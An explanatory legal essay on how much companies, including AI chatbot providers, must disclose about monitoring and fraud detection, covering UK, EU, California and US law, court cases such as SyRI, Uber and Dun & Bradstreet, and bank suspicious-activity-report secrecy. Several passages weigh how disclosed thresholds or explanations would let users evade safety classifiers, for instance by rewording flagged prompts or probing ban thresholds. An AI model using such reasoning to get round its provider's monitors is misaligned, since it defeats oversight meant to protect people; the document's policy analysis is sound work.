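The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closer to requiring providers to disclose their monitoring methods. Section 10(7) covers "proactive technology", which includes software that scans content for illegal material, profiles users or looks for suspicious behaviour. A service that uses such technology to meet its duties on illegal content must describe it in its terms of service, including "the kind of technology, when it is used, and how it works".

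Section 10(7) has no exception for crime prevention. The safeguard against helping offenders is the vagueness of "how it works", which can mean anything from a paragraph to a technical manual. Ofcom, the regulator, repeats the Act's wording in its code of practice and concentrates on readability, recommending that terms be easy to find, work with assistive technology and suit the reading age of the youngest person allowed to use the service. A description that a 13-year-old can follow is unlikely to contain much that would help a determined offender.

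The words "when it is used" could be more of a problem. Suppose a service scans public posts but not private messages. From an honest description, an offender would learn to use private messages, just as Lazear's drivers speed where they know there is no patrol. But a parent would want to know this too, and an offender could probably discover it by watching what gets removed. The service could reduce the risk by scanning more widely, but everyone would have less privacy.

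As Parliament passed it, the Act covers services where users can come across one another's content, and section 27 places a parallel duty on search services. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that a generative AI tool can fall into either group, for instance if users share chatbots they have made or if the tool searches several websites. The Act does not cover a private conversation with a chatbot that has neither feature. The duty also applies only to technology for dealing with illegal content, so a provider would not have to explain a classifier that only enforced its own commercial rules, such as a ban on using its model to build a competitor.

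### Scanning private messages in the EU

EU law allows companies to monitor for online child sexual abuse, one of the most serious online crimes, but imposes unusually extensive disclosure duties on them. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, and since December 2020 it has covered webmail, messaging apps and internet calls. Regulation 2021/1232 made an exception to that protection so that companies could voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material and for adults grooming children.

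That regulation expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted in March against extending it, as Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* records. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2026) noted in June that a lapsed law could not be extended, so the text would have to pass again as a new one. It passed in July as Regulation 2026/1881, which lasts until 3 April 2028. Between the two regulations, companies had no specific EU legal basis for scanning, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

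The final text from the Council of the EU requires companies that scan to inform users "in a clear, prominent and comprehensible way". The notice has to cover the scanning, "the logic behind the measures", and the possibility that the company will share personal data with the police. Companies must also publish yearly reports, the first due about the end of January 2027, which will include the number of cases found, complaints and their outcomes, and the number and ratio of false positives for each technology.

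An error rate of this kind mostly helps lawful users, who can see how often the software wrongly flags people. Someone trading in abuse images would find it more useful to know how many images the software misses, which the regulation does not expressly require companies to publish. The regulation also has no exception letting a company scan without giving general notice. EU legislators evidently thought that companies could disclose this much and still catch offenders.

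Companies have a narrower duty to notify individual users. If a company removes content, blocks an account or suspends a service, it must tell the user how to complain to the company, to a regulator and to a court. Reporting a user to the police does not by itself trigger this duty. The regulation gives users a right to a judicial remedy if scanning has infringed their rights, but if a company reports a user without closing the account, that user may not know there is anything to challenge. To reduce mistaken reports, a human must confirm any report of grooming or previously unknown material before the company sends it.

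The rules cover communication between people, so a person's conversation with a chatbot appears to fall outside them. Messages between users of an AI service might be covered. The regulation also excludes calls, other audio, and end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), they have provisionally left encrypted messages out and were due to meet again on 8 December. They have yet to decide whether to limit scanning to specific targets and require a judge's approval. Such limits would change what companies could safely disclose. Companies could tell all users that a judge can authorise scanning with little harm, but telling a suspect that scanning had begun would defeat its purpose.

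### California's exception for security and fraud

California's privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses software to replace human decision-making in a "significant decision" must tell people beforehand what the software is for and how it uses their personal information. People can then ask about the software's logic and the outcome in their own case. The rules combine general notice, some disclosure of methods, and individual notice on request.

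Under the rules, a business may leave trade secrets out of its notice, along with information that would compromise its ability to investigate security incidents, protect people's physical safety, or "resist malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal actions" directed at the business. It must still give the rest of the notice. A lender, for example, could withhold how it spots a forged payslip but would still have to tell applicants that software decides on their loans.

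These rules don't cover most safety monitoring by chatbot providers, because they apply only to significant decisions, meaning those about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Closing a ChatGPT account for suspected fraud is not a significant decision, though rejecting a job applicant based on a chatbot's assessment may well be. Providers must still follow the privacy act's ordinary rules, which require a business to tell people what categories of data it collects and why. The exception is useful mainly as a model for other laws, because it lets a company withhold details that evaders could exploit, but not the existence of the system.

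### When silence is deceptive

Where no specific law applies, a company may still have to disclose monitoring if staying silent would mislead its customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its 1983 policy statement, an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect their choices. EU consumer law also prohibits businesses from leaving out or hiding material information that customers need to make a decision.

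A company can break these rules in two ways. It may break a promise of privacy, for instance by advertising chats that nobody else can see while contractors read them. Or it may tell the truth but leave out what users need to understand it. Whether an omission misleads users depends on what they already assume, which can change. If most users have learned from news of arrests that staff can read their conversations, saying nothing about human review is less deceptive than it was when few suspected that anyone did.

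In a 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's home camera company, gave all its employees and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine access to customers' videos, whether or not they needed it for their work. One employee watched thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. The FTC also alleged that until January 2018 Ring had not properly told customers that people might review their recordings, including to train algorithms. In its terms of service, Ring claimed only a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development".

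Ring settled for $5.8 million, so no court decided whether its terms were adequate, and the FTC's case was stronger than one about notice alone because Ring had also handled intimate videos carelessly. The complaint is still relevant to chatbots because people tell them things as private as what a bedroom camera records, and a phrase like "improving our services" does not suggest that a stranger may read those conversations. Even a provider that strictly limits its reviewers' access would need to tell users that reviewers exist.

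The launch of Claude Fable 5 could have led to a similar complaint, because the launch post left out the hidden safeguard and answer quality would probably have been material to developers. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the system card, but under the FTC's policy statement, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim. In Anthropic's defense, it expected the safeguard to affect very little traffic, and many of the people it targeted would have read the card.

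Consumer law puts much less pressure on companies to reveal their methods. A customer who doesn't know that a classifier acts on scores of 70 or more doesn't hold a false belief about the product. Leaving out the threshold therefore misleads almost nobody, unless the company has contradicted it, for example by claiming to flag only the most extreme messages.

Companies can also mislead people by changing their practices. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies in a blog post that it may be unfair or deceptive to adopt "more permissive data practices" and announce them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms. Their examples were sharing data with third parties and using it to train AI. OpenAI could face the same problem because it applied its broader standard for police referrals for some time before publishing it. But a staff blog post is not binding law,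 and OpenAI could argue that its privacy policy had always allowed such reports.

### Is a clause in the terms enough?

Companies usually disclose monitoring in terms of service or a privacy policy, which most users accept without reading. A user who did read Anthropic's earlier *Privacy Policy* for Claude would have found safety review mentioned in a sentence about training. Anthropic promised not to train its models on users' conversations unless, among other exceptions, they were "flagged for Trust & Safety review", in which case it could use them to improve its detection of rule-breaking.

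The rest of the explanation was in two other sections. In one, on aggregated data, Anthropic wrote that it separated flagged material from the user's identity before training on it, but might "re-identify" it to enforce its rules against the person responsible. In the other, it reserved the right to disclose personal data where necessary to protect anyone's health and safety. A user who put these three passages together could have worked out that a flagged threat might lead Anthropic to report them to the police by name. Anthropic did not describe in any of the passages who would read a conversation or how serious it had to be.

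Small changes in such a document are hard to notice. Anthropic's even older *Privacy Policy* allowed some disclosures to third parties where the law "required" them, and the later version changed "required" to "permitted or required". This gave Anthropic much more freedom, because the law permits many disclosures that it does not require. Even a user who had read the earlier version would probably have had to compare the two side by side to notice.

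The current version of Anthropic's privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026. According to a comparison by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic had published it a month earlier. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarises the changes in plain language and links to previous versions, which makes it harder to accuse the company of changing the policy quietly. But in the summary, Anthropic tells users that "you can control whether your conversations are used to improve Anthropic's AI models". According to ConductAtlas, the full policy makes an exception for conversations that Anthropic flags for safety review. People who read only the summary would not find out that opting out doesn't cover flagged conversations, even those flagged by mistake.

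A clause like this works better as legal permission than as notice. It helps the company show that it disclosed the practice, and journalists and regulators can hold the company to it. It does much less for a woman about to describe her divorce, because she would have to find the clause and work out what it meant for her. Anthropic's help pages explain the flagging more directly, but she would have to look for those too.

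Canadian regulators have obtained a more visible notice from OpenAI. *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026) describes a joint federal and provincial investigation of early ChatGPT models. The regulators found that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent and that many users did not know the company was training ChatGPT on their data. OpenAI promised to warn people who use ChatGPT on the web without logging in that it may review their chats and use them for training, and to advise them not to share sensitive information. The warning must appear before their first prompt, and OpenAI had three months from May 2026 to introduce it.

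The investigation was about training, not safety monitoring, but a similar sentence could cover both. Users would see it while they can still decide what to type. A fraudster would learn from it only that someone may read the chat, which OpenAI has already published in several places. The more likely drawback is that lawful users will see the warning and hold back. Some will be sensibly protecting themselves, as the regulators intended, but others may avoid a question they had good reason to ask.

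### Redactions under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. The largest must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework may describe monitoring that helps prevent, for example, biological attacks. When any of these developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes general restrictions on the model's use. A company can withhold details from these documents, and SB 53 does not require it to tell users that it reads their conversations.

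Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the unredacted text for five years. For example, a developer could black out the signs that its biology classifier detects and write that it had removed detection details to protect public safety, so readers would at least know that something was missing and why.

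Redaction for public safety suits disclosures about monitoring methods well, because a provider can remove one dangerous paragraph and leave the rest. The trade secrets ground is easier to misuse. A company embarrassed by a high rate of false positives could call the figure commercially sensitive, and readers could not check that claim. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators automatically receive the unredacted version, whereas SB 53 only requires the developer to keep it. Anthropic went further than SB 53 requires when it showed outside reviewers its full February 2026 risk report.

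SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore withhold the details of a weak safeguard but would risk a penalty for describing the safeguard as strong.

None of these laws expressly requires a company to publish its thresholds or code. Where they do require a company to disclose its methods, an outline is usually enough.

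| Law | General notice | Rule disclosure | Method disclosure | Individual notice | Aggregate reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Yes | No | Logic of significant, solely automated decisions | On request | No |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 14(1) and 15 | Yes | Yes | Outline of tools | Under Article 17 instead | Yearly, with error rates |
| UK Online Safety Act, section 10(7) | Yes, for illegal content | No | Kind of technology, when used and how it works | No | No |
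| EU Regulation 2026/1881 on scanning messages | Yes | No | Logic of the scanning | After a removal, block or suspension | Yearly, with false positives |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Yes, for significant decisions | No | How the software uses personal data, except security details | On request | No |
| US ban on deceptive practices | If silence would mislead | If silence would mislead | Rarely | If silence would mislead | No |
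| California's SB 53 | No | General restrictions on use | Outline of safeguards, with redactions | No | No |

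## Courts and the claim that explanation helps fraudsters

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, but it does not specify how much a company or government can keep secret. Between 2020 and 2025, courts in The Hague, Amsterdam and Luxembourg heard cases about organisations that did not want to explain their scoring systems. The Dutch government and two ride-hailing companies argued that explanations would help people evade their checks, while a credit agency wanted to protect its trade secrets.

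### A welfare model that the judges could not check

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. The Hague District Court (2020) described the system in its ruling against it. Local councils, the tax office, the immigration service and other public bodies could ask the social affairs minister to link their records on the residents of a neighbourhood. The law allowed them to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and pensions. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that those categories would not cover.

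Software replaced names and addresses with codes and then checked the records against a risk model. The model gave points for each indicator of possible fraud, with more points for rarer indicators, and anyone whose total reached a cut-off became a potential hit. Analysts at a government inspectorate reviewed the hits under people's real names and decided who deserved investigation. The minister then issued a risk report on each of those people. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask to see it.

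The government announced each project in its official gazette, but it had no duty to write to the people whose records it searched or those it issued risk reports about. They could find out only by asking, unless an investigation followed. The government kept each project's model, indicators and data secret, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour.

This fear was more reasonable for some indicators than for others. The government had given parliament a few examples, such as a person who rents several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles within a short time, or a welfare claimant with savings in a bank account that the tax office knows about but the council does not. If the garages scored 5 points, the account scored 6, and the cut-off was 10, a fraudster with both would score 11. If he knew the model, he could give up the garages and fall below the cut-off with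 6. To remove the other indicator, he would have to declare the account to the council or hide the money from the tax office too. Publishing the second indicator would therefore have weakened detection much less than publishing the first.

Several civil liberties groups and an association of psychotherapists' practices sued, with the support of a trade union. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the interference is allowed by law, serves a recognised aim, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition requires a pressing social need and a fair balance between the government's aim and the loss of privacy.

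The court accepted that there was a pressing need to fight welfare fraud. Nobody disputed the State's estimate that it came to between €500 million and €1 billion, and the judges agreed that governments should use new technology against it. They did not require proof in advance that SyRI caught fraudsters.

SyRI failed the fair balance test, largely because nobody outside the government could verify what it did. The State called the model a simple decision tree that compared existing records, while the claimants called it an untargeted dragnet that used self-learning software. The Hague District Court could not tell who was right, because the State had not shown it the model or given it any other information it could check. The State also said it had validated the model and tested the indicators, but offered no evidence.

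The secrecy also left people unable to defend themselves against a risk report, since they did not know what had led to it. It could also have hidden discrimination. The State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the judges saw a risk that the model would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. Human analysts were supposed to remove false positives, but the government kept their method secret too, so the court did not consider them a sufficient safeguard.

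The judges objected that the State had put nothing in place of the missing information. They did not say that it was wrong about evasion. In their view, the law needed to provide insight into the model "or at least" other safeguards to make up for the lack of it. That wording suggests that a government could keep its indicators from the public if an independent body checked them. The law was also at fault for letting officials link a very large amount of data without an independent body first reviewing whether a project needed all of it.

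The court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, but it refused to order the State to hand over the risk models from two past projects. The claimants could request the models through a separate administrative procedure, and the State did not have to disclose them merely because the legislation was unlawful.

### Drivers accused of fraud

The Dutch government used SyRI to choose whom to investigate, while Uber used its fraud software to help decide who could keep working. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling in the drivers' case, reports that Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and maintained that two members of its risk team had to agree on every such decision. The drivers believed software had made the decisions and wanted to know how. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that they had received a notice accusing them of fraud and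 lost much of their income.

Two related cases went to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal at the same time. In one, Uber had accused six British drivers of fraud "or activities that may otherwise harm Uber, its users, and others", as quoted by WageIndicator. A driver can hardly answer an accusation that broad. In the other, according to WageIndicator, drivers for Ola, an Uber competitor, asked about the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" that the company kept on them, and about how it allocated trips.

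Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the companies resisted disclosing information about fraud allegations, arguing that it would undermine the security of their platforms and expose trade secrets. (The headline is mistaken, since the rulings were about data, not employment status.)

On 4 April 2023, the court rejected both arguments and found largely for the drivers (Lomas, 2023, *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*). The companies had to disclose the personal data and profiling behind the fraud scores and earnings profiles. According to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, they also had to give drivers meaningful information about the logic of their systems for detecting fraud, matching drivers with passengers and setting prices. A company could not use trade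 secrecy to withhold what a driver needed to understand a decision.

Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the judges considered the reviews by Uber's two employees merely symbolic. The duty to explain a system's logic is strongest when software decides alone, so Uber might have owed the drivers less of an explanation if the two employees had studied the evidence and been free to disagree with the software. A company that wants to keep its methods secret therefore has a reason to pay for proper human review, which protects people from some mistakes even if nobody explains the software to them.

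The claim that explanation helps fraudsters seems weaker when applied to one driver's case than when stated in general. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's software had flagged some of the drivers suspended between 2018 and 2022 for apparently taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares. If Uber tells a driver that it suspects him because of a detour on 3 March, an honest driver can point out that the police had closed the road that day. A dishonest driver learns very little, because he already knew that he had taken a detour. But if Uber told all its drivers that the software ignored detours that added less than 15 per cent to a trip, some could add 14 per cent to every trip without being flagged.

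The drivers won their appeal but did not get their explanation straight away. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply with court order*, a statement from the drivers' union, ADCU, quotes the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, calling the refusal "highly objectionable". For a company of Uber's size, a €584,000 penalty may be cheaper than revealing something it considers valuable.

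### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the courts call CK, because an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it sent her also indicated that her credit standing was very good.

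An Austrian court decided in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better explanation, or at least better reasons for withholding one. The city authority enforcing that decision then concluded that the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. CK challenged this in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to specify what the company should disclose.

The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores that the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. This would have revealed the method and information about other people, so the Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

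In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The judges reasoned that people cannot effectively use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, and it must show which of the person's data the company used and how. A company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex.

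An algorithm's text does not meet that standard. The judges ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficient explanation. If the agency had sent CK a formula with 40 coefficients, she would have had all the logic but still not known why she could not have a phone. The judges also cited official guidance that a company need not disclose its full algorithm. The GDPR therefore does not require the kind of disclosure that would most help evaders, and such disclosure would not satisfy it.

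The judges also suggested explaining a score by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. The agency might have told CK, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. That explanation is short and easy to understand, and it would have shown her what to dispute if the agency had the wrong date.

How much such an explanation helps an evader depends on what the system measures. The Vienna expert's examples of CK's data were her date of birth, address and sex. She could not change her date of birth, and she had little reason to move house for a €10 phone contract. A chatbot user who learned that a request would have passed without a certain phrase could delete it and try again within seconds. The court's suggestion would be safe for an AI service if the explanation covered facts that are hard to fake,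 but risky if it covered wording.

### Showing the secret to a judge or regulator

Dun & Bradstreet could still claim that part of the explanation was a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection regulator or the court handling the case. The regulator or court then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the information contains other people's data.

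Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a trade secret. The judges found this incompatible with the GDPR because whether to grant access depends on the facts of each case, and a national law may not decide that in advance. The outcome also cannot be that the person is told nothing.

Regulators can demand any information they need from a company, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave the job. Courts that hear lawsuits over stolen trade secrets can take other precautions, such as restricting hearings and removing sensitive passages from judgments, but at least one person from each side must have access to the secret. Those precautions would be useless to a company trying to keep its fraud signals from a suspected fraudster, so it is important that the judge or regulator can examine the signals alone.

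CK's case shows why someone should check an agency's explanation against the real calculation. The explanation she received contradicted the agency's decision, and she could not find out whether the agency had made a mistake, used a different score or told her something untrue. A regulator with access to the calculation could have found out without giving her the formula. A similar examination could have resolved the disagreement over what kind of software SyRI was if the Dutch government had been willing to show the judges its model.

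The drawback of confidential examination is that the person who knows most about the facts does not see the evidence. If a fraud model counts three cars against a man, and two of them belong to his late father, he can correct the mistake only if someone tells him the cars were counted. A judge who sees only the model might consider the indicator sensible. Confidential examination works best for checking how a system operates and whether the company has described it honestly, but it is a poor substitute for telling people which facts about them the company relied on.

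Dun & Bradstreet wanted to protect its business and did not argue that CK would cheat, so the judgment does not directly settle how much weight a risk of evasion deserves. But a company that builds a fraud detector will probably call it a trade secret, since the detector is valuable partly because outsiders don't know how it works. The company would then have to show the detector to the regulator or court, which could consider the risk of evasion when deciding how much to disclose.

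### Decisions after 2025

Courts have continued to rule on automated credit decisions. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered the credit agency Schufa to explain how it calculated individual scores, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

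The Uber fine in PPC Land's title is closer to safety monitoring, because it concerned suspected fraud. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions Uber made about European drivers between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that Uber had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud without human involvement. The Dutch authority found the same for temporary and permanent deactivations over low customer ratings.

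Uber is appealing. Sterling reports that the company says its fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed every case before it permanently removed anyone for fraud, and that it never automated permanent deactivations for any reason. Even if this is right, a short suspension can hurt a driver who relies on the app to pay rent. The authority's deputy chair stressed that drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next".

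The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. On PPC Land's reading, telling a driver that his account is closed does not fulfil that duty. Uber could probably have corrected both faults by having a person check each case and telling drivers what its software looked for, without revealing the exact point at which a detour became suspicious.

More detailed rules may follow. In April 2026, the Dutch authority consulted the public on a draft about explaining automated decisions, which covers how far trade secrets can limit an explanation. But the underlying law may change first, because the European Commission has proposed replacing the individual right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which companies may let software decide. The proposal would also make clear that a company may automate a decision even when a person could have made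 it.

### What a banned AI user could ask for

None of these cases involved an AI service, so we can only infer what they mean for someone banned from ChatGPT or Claude. For example, a programmer in Lyon who tests the security of her clients' websites might use an AI service every day until the provider closes her account for suspected hacking.

She would first have to show that software alone had made the decision and that it affected her significantly. Her lost income would help prove the significant effect, as it did for the Uber drivers. If the provider replied that an employee had approved the ban, she could ask what the employee had looked at and whether they had the authority to overrule the software. After the Amsterdam ruling, a reviewer who approved whatever the classifier flagged would probably not count as human involvement.

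If she succeeded, she could ask which conversations had led to the ban, which prohibited use the provider suspected, and why those conversations had raised that suspicion. She could also ask for any flags or scores on her account, because the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the credit profile an agency generated about CK as data that CK had a right to access. A good answer might be that a classifier for cyberattacks had repeatedly flagged her in May for requesting code to break into two named websites, that software had then closed her account, and that proof of the owners' permission would have changed the result. She could reply by sending her contracts.

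This answer would help a criminal very little. He already knows which websites he asked about, and forging a contract takes more effort than rewording a prompt. The provider would also be wise to write "repeatedly" instead of "three times", because other users could learn from the exact number how many flags they can get before the provider acts, and the programmer does not need it to defend herself.

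She probably could not demand the classifier's weights, its threshold or a version of her request that would have passed. The judgment does not require providers to disclose the full algorithm, and these details would directly help people evade the classifier. But her messages are personal data, and under a strict reading of the court's suggestion about "different data", a provider might have to tell her which words had changed the outcome. The provider could answer that facts about her work explain the decision better than individual words do, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree. If she believed that the classifier had misread harmless code, the provider might have to show the regulator or court what it had withheld from her.

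Regulators could not examine many such disputes. If 1 per cent of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 had led to a request for an individual explanation, the company would have had to write 114,000 explanations, or about 630 a day. Providers would be tempted to send standard paragraphs, which may be as uninformative as the "equal weighting" explanation that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK. A regulator could achieve more by examining a classifier and its error rates once than by taking up complaints one at a time.

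Someone with a hundred accounts could try to collect a hundred explanations and compare them for clues, but they would lose an account for each explanation and might have to prove their identity to get it. Most fraudsters would therefore find it quicker and safer to keep rewording their prompts.

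## Banks: suspicious activity reports that customers may not be told about

European courts have made companies explain suspicions that they wanted to keep secret, but banking law prohibits some disclosures. A bank may tell all its customers that it monitors their payments, but an employee can go to prison for telling customers that the bank has reported them to the authorities. This ban is the strongest precedent for an AI company that wants to avoid notifying individual users.

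### The US ban

The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks, casinos, insurers and some other firms to file a suspicious activity report, or SAR, when they detect signs of money laundering, terrorist financing or certain other crimes. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(2), a firm and its staff may not notify "any person involved in the transaction that the transaction has been reported". Government officials who know about a report may not tell those people either, unless their official duties require it.

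FinCEN's regulations extend the ban to any information that would reveal that a SAR exists. FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) explains why a bank also must not disclose that it hasn't filed one. For example, someone suing a bank might ask for its files on three companies, which record whether the bank reported each of them. If the bank hands over two files and withholds the third, it reveals which company it reported. Staff therefore have to decline to say whether the bank has reported any customer.

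FinCEN's *SAR Confidentiality Reminder for Internal and External Counsel of Financial Institutions* (2012) gives three reasons for the secrecy. Disclosure could tip off suspects, discourage firms from filing reports, and endanger the people who file them. Only the first reason concerns evasion. A clerk who reports a violent customer, for example, would need protection even if the customer could do nothing to hinder the police.

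In 2012, FinCEN listed the penalties for unauthorized disclosure of a report as civil fines of up to $100,000 per violation, criminal fines of up to $250,000, and up to five years in prison. A bank whose poor controls led to a leak could also owe up to $25,000 a day. The law also protects firms from civil lawsuits over the reports they file.

Firms may show a SAR to FinCEN, law enforcement and the regulators that examine them. The facts behind the report, such as the dates and amounts of payments, are not secret under this law. FinCEN refused to create a procedure for banks to show a SAR privately to a judge in a civil case, reasoning that a bank could usually make its point with the underlying documents. For credit scores, by contrast, the EU's highest court required companies to show a regulator or court what they want to withhold.

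### The UK's test of likely harm

Under section 333A of the UK's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, people in regulated businesses, such as banks and many law firms, commit a crime if they reveal that someone has made a report and doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. It is a separate offence to reveal that the authorities are conducting or considering a money laundering investigation, if that is likely to prejudice the investigation. The maximum penalty for either offence is two years in prison, a fine, or both.

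The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation*, a guide for solicitors, says that a person commits the first offence only if they know or suspect that the disclosure is likely to do this harm. The Act also allows some disclosures within a firm or corporate group, between certain institutions, and to supervisors. A lawyer or accountant may warn a client in order to dissuade them from committing an offence.

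The Court of Appeal considered the second offence for the first time in 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence* (2026). William Osmond, a solicitor, had acted for a client who bought a London property with the help of a £4 million loan. When the Serious Fraud Office demanded information about the purchase, Osmond told the client and later discussed with him how to answer. He argued on appeal that the client already knew about the wider investigation, which the press had covered heavily. The judges upheld his conviction because the client had not known that investigators were looking at this purchase.

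Public knowledge that an investigation exists therefore does not excuse a private warning about its target. The court also held that prosecutors need not prove that a disclosure damaged an investigation. It observed that telling a suspect is often inherently likely to harm the investigation, since the suspect may destroy or alter evidence or agree a story with others.

The UK test would in principle let a bank tell a customer about a report once doing so could no longer cause harm. But banks often don't know whether the police are still interested, and an employee who guesses wrong risks prosecution, so employees are safest saying nothing, even when telling the customer would do no harm.

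### One customer, from alert to closed account

Individual suspicious activity reports are secret, but some reporting thresholds are public. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some people split their deposits to stay below that limit. This is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime. The published threshold helped people evade the cash report, but banks treat a series of deposits just under the limit as suspicious, which can lead to a suspicious activity report. An AI provider could similarly treat a long series of small changes to a blocked request as a sign of probing.

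Suppose a restaurant owner in Ohio makes eight cash deposits in a month, each between $9,000 and $9,800. Her insurance covers only $10,000 in cash on the premises, so she goes to the bank whenever she has nearly that much. The bank's software raises an alert.

At this point the bank may ask her where the money comes from and why she deposits it this way. Her insurance policy could quickly clear up the matter. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators on 2 September, lists such questions among the communications that would not normally reveal a SAR. The bank may also tell her about common fraud schemes. The regulators evidently accept that a money launderer would learn from the same questions that the bank had noticed his deposits.

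If the bank still suspects her, it normally has 30 days from detecting the activity to file a SAR. It may keep discussing the deposits with her, but if she asks whether it has reported her, it must neither confirm nor deny it. She may never think to ask, because a bank can file a SAR without taking any action on the account (*Talk to Your Customers*, on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry, 2026).

The bank may instead close the account. It is allowed to tell the customer that it suspects fraud or other suspicious activity, and to name the deposits that led to the suspicion. Sharing these underlying facts doesn't count as revealing a SAR, even though FinCEN and the other regulators acknowledge that someone who knows the rules could deduce from this that the bank has probably filed one.

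In London, the customer might notice a problem sooner, because her bank may hold up a payment. A UK bank that suspects that money comes from crime can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against money laundering charges before it moves the money. It has to wait up to seven working days for an answer, and a refusal can block the payment for another 31 days or more. The delay could make her rent late, and the bank may be unable to tell her why. UK firms made 57,666 of these requests in 2024–25, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a newsletter for insolvency practitioners.

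The US rule hides less from a professional criminal than it seems to. If the bank questions his deposits and then closes his account, he will assume it has reported him, because he knows what he did. But he can't be certain, and he doesn't know when the bank filed the report or whether anyone is acting on it. The restaurant owner, like the innocent family with hamburger wrappers in the car, lacks the criminal's experience and may never have heard of SARs.

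### How much the reports are used

US firms filed 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In the UK, the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* give a total of 866,616 for 2024–25. By comparison, OpenAI made about 200 referrals to police in a recent quarter.

Investigators do use the reports. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, searched FinCEN's data in 94 per cent of their cases in 2025. Based on calculations from FinCEN's percentages, about one in ten of their new investigations began with a SAR, while SARs were associated with the main subject in about seven in ten of those investigations. The reports therefore seem to support existing suspicions more often than they start an investigation.

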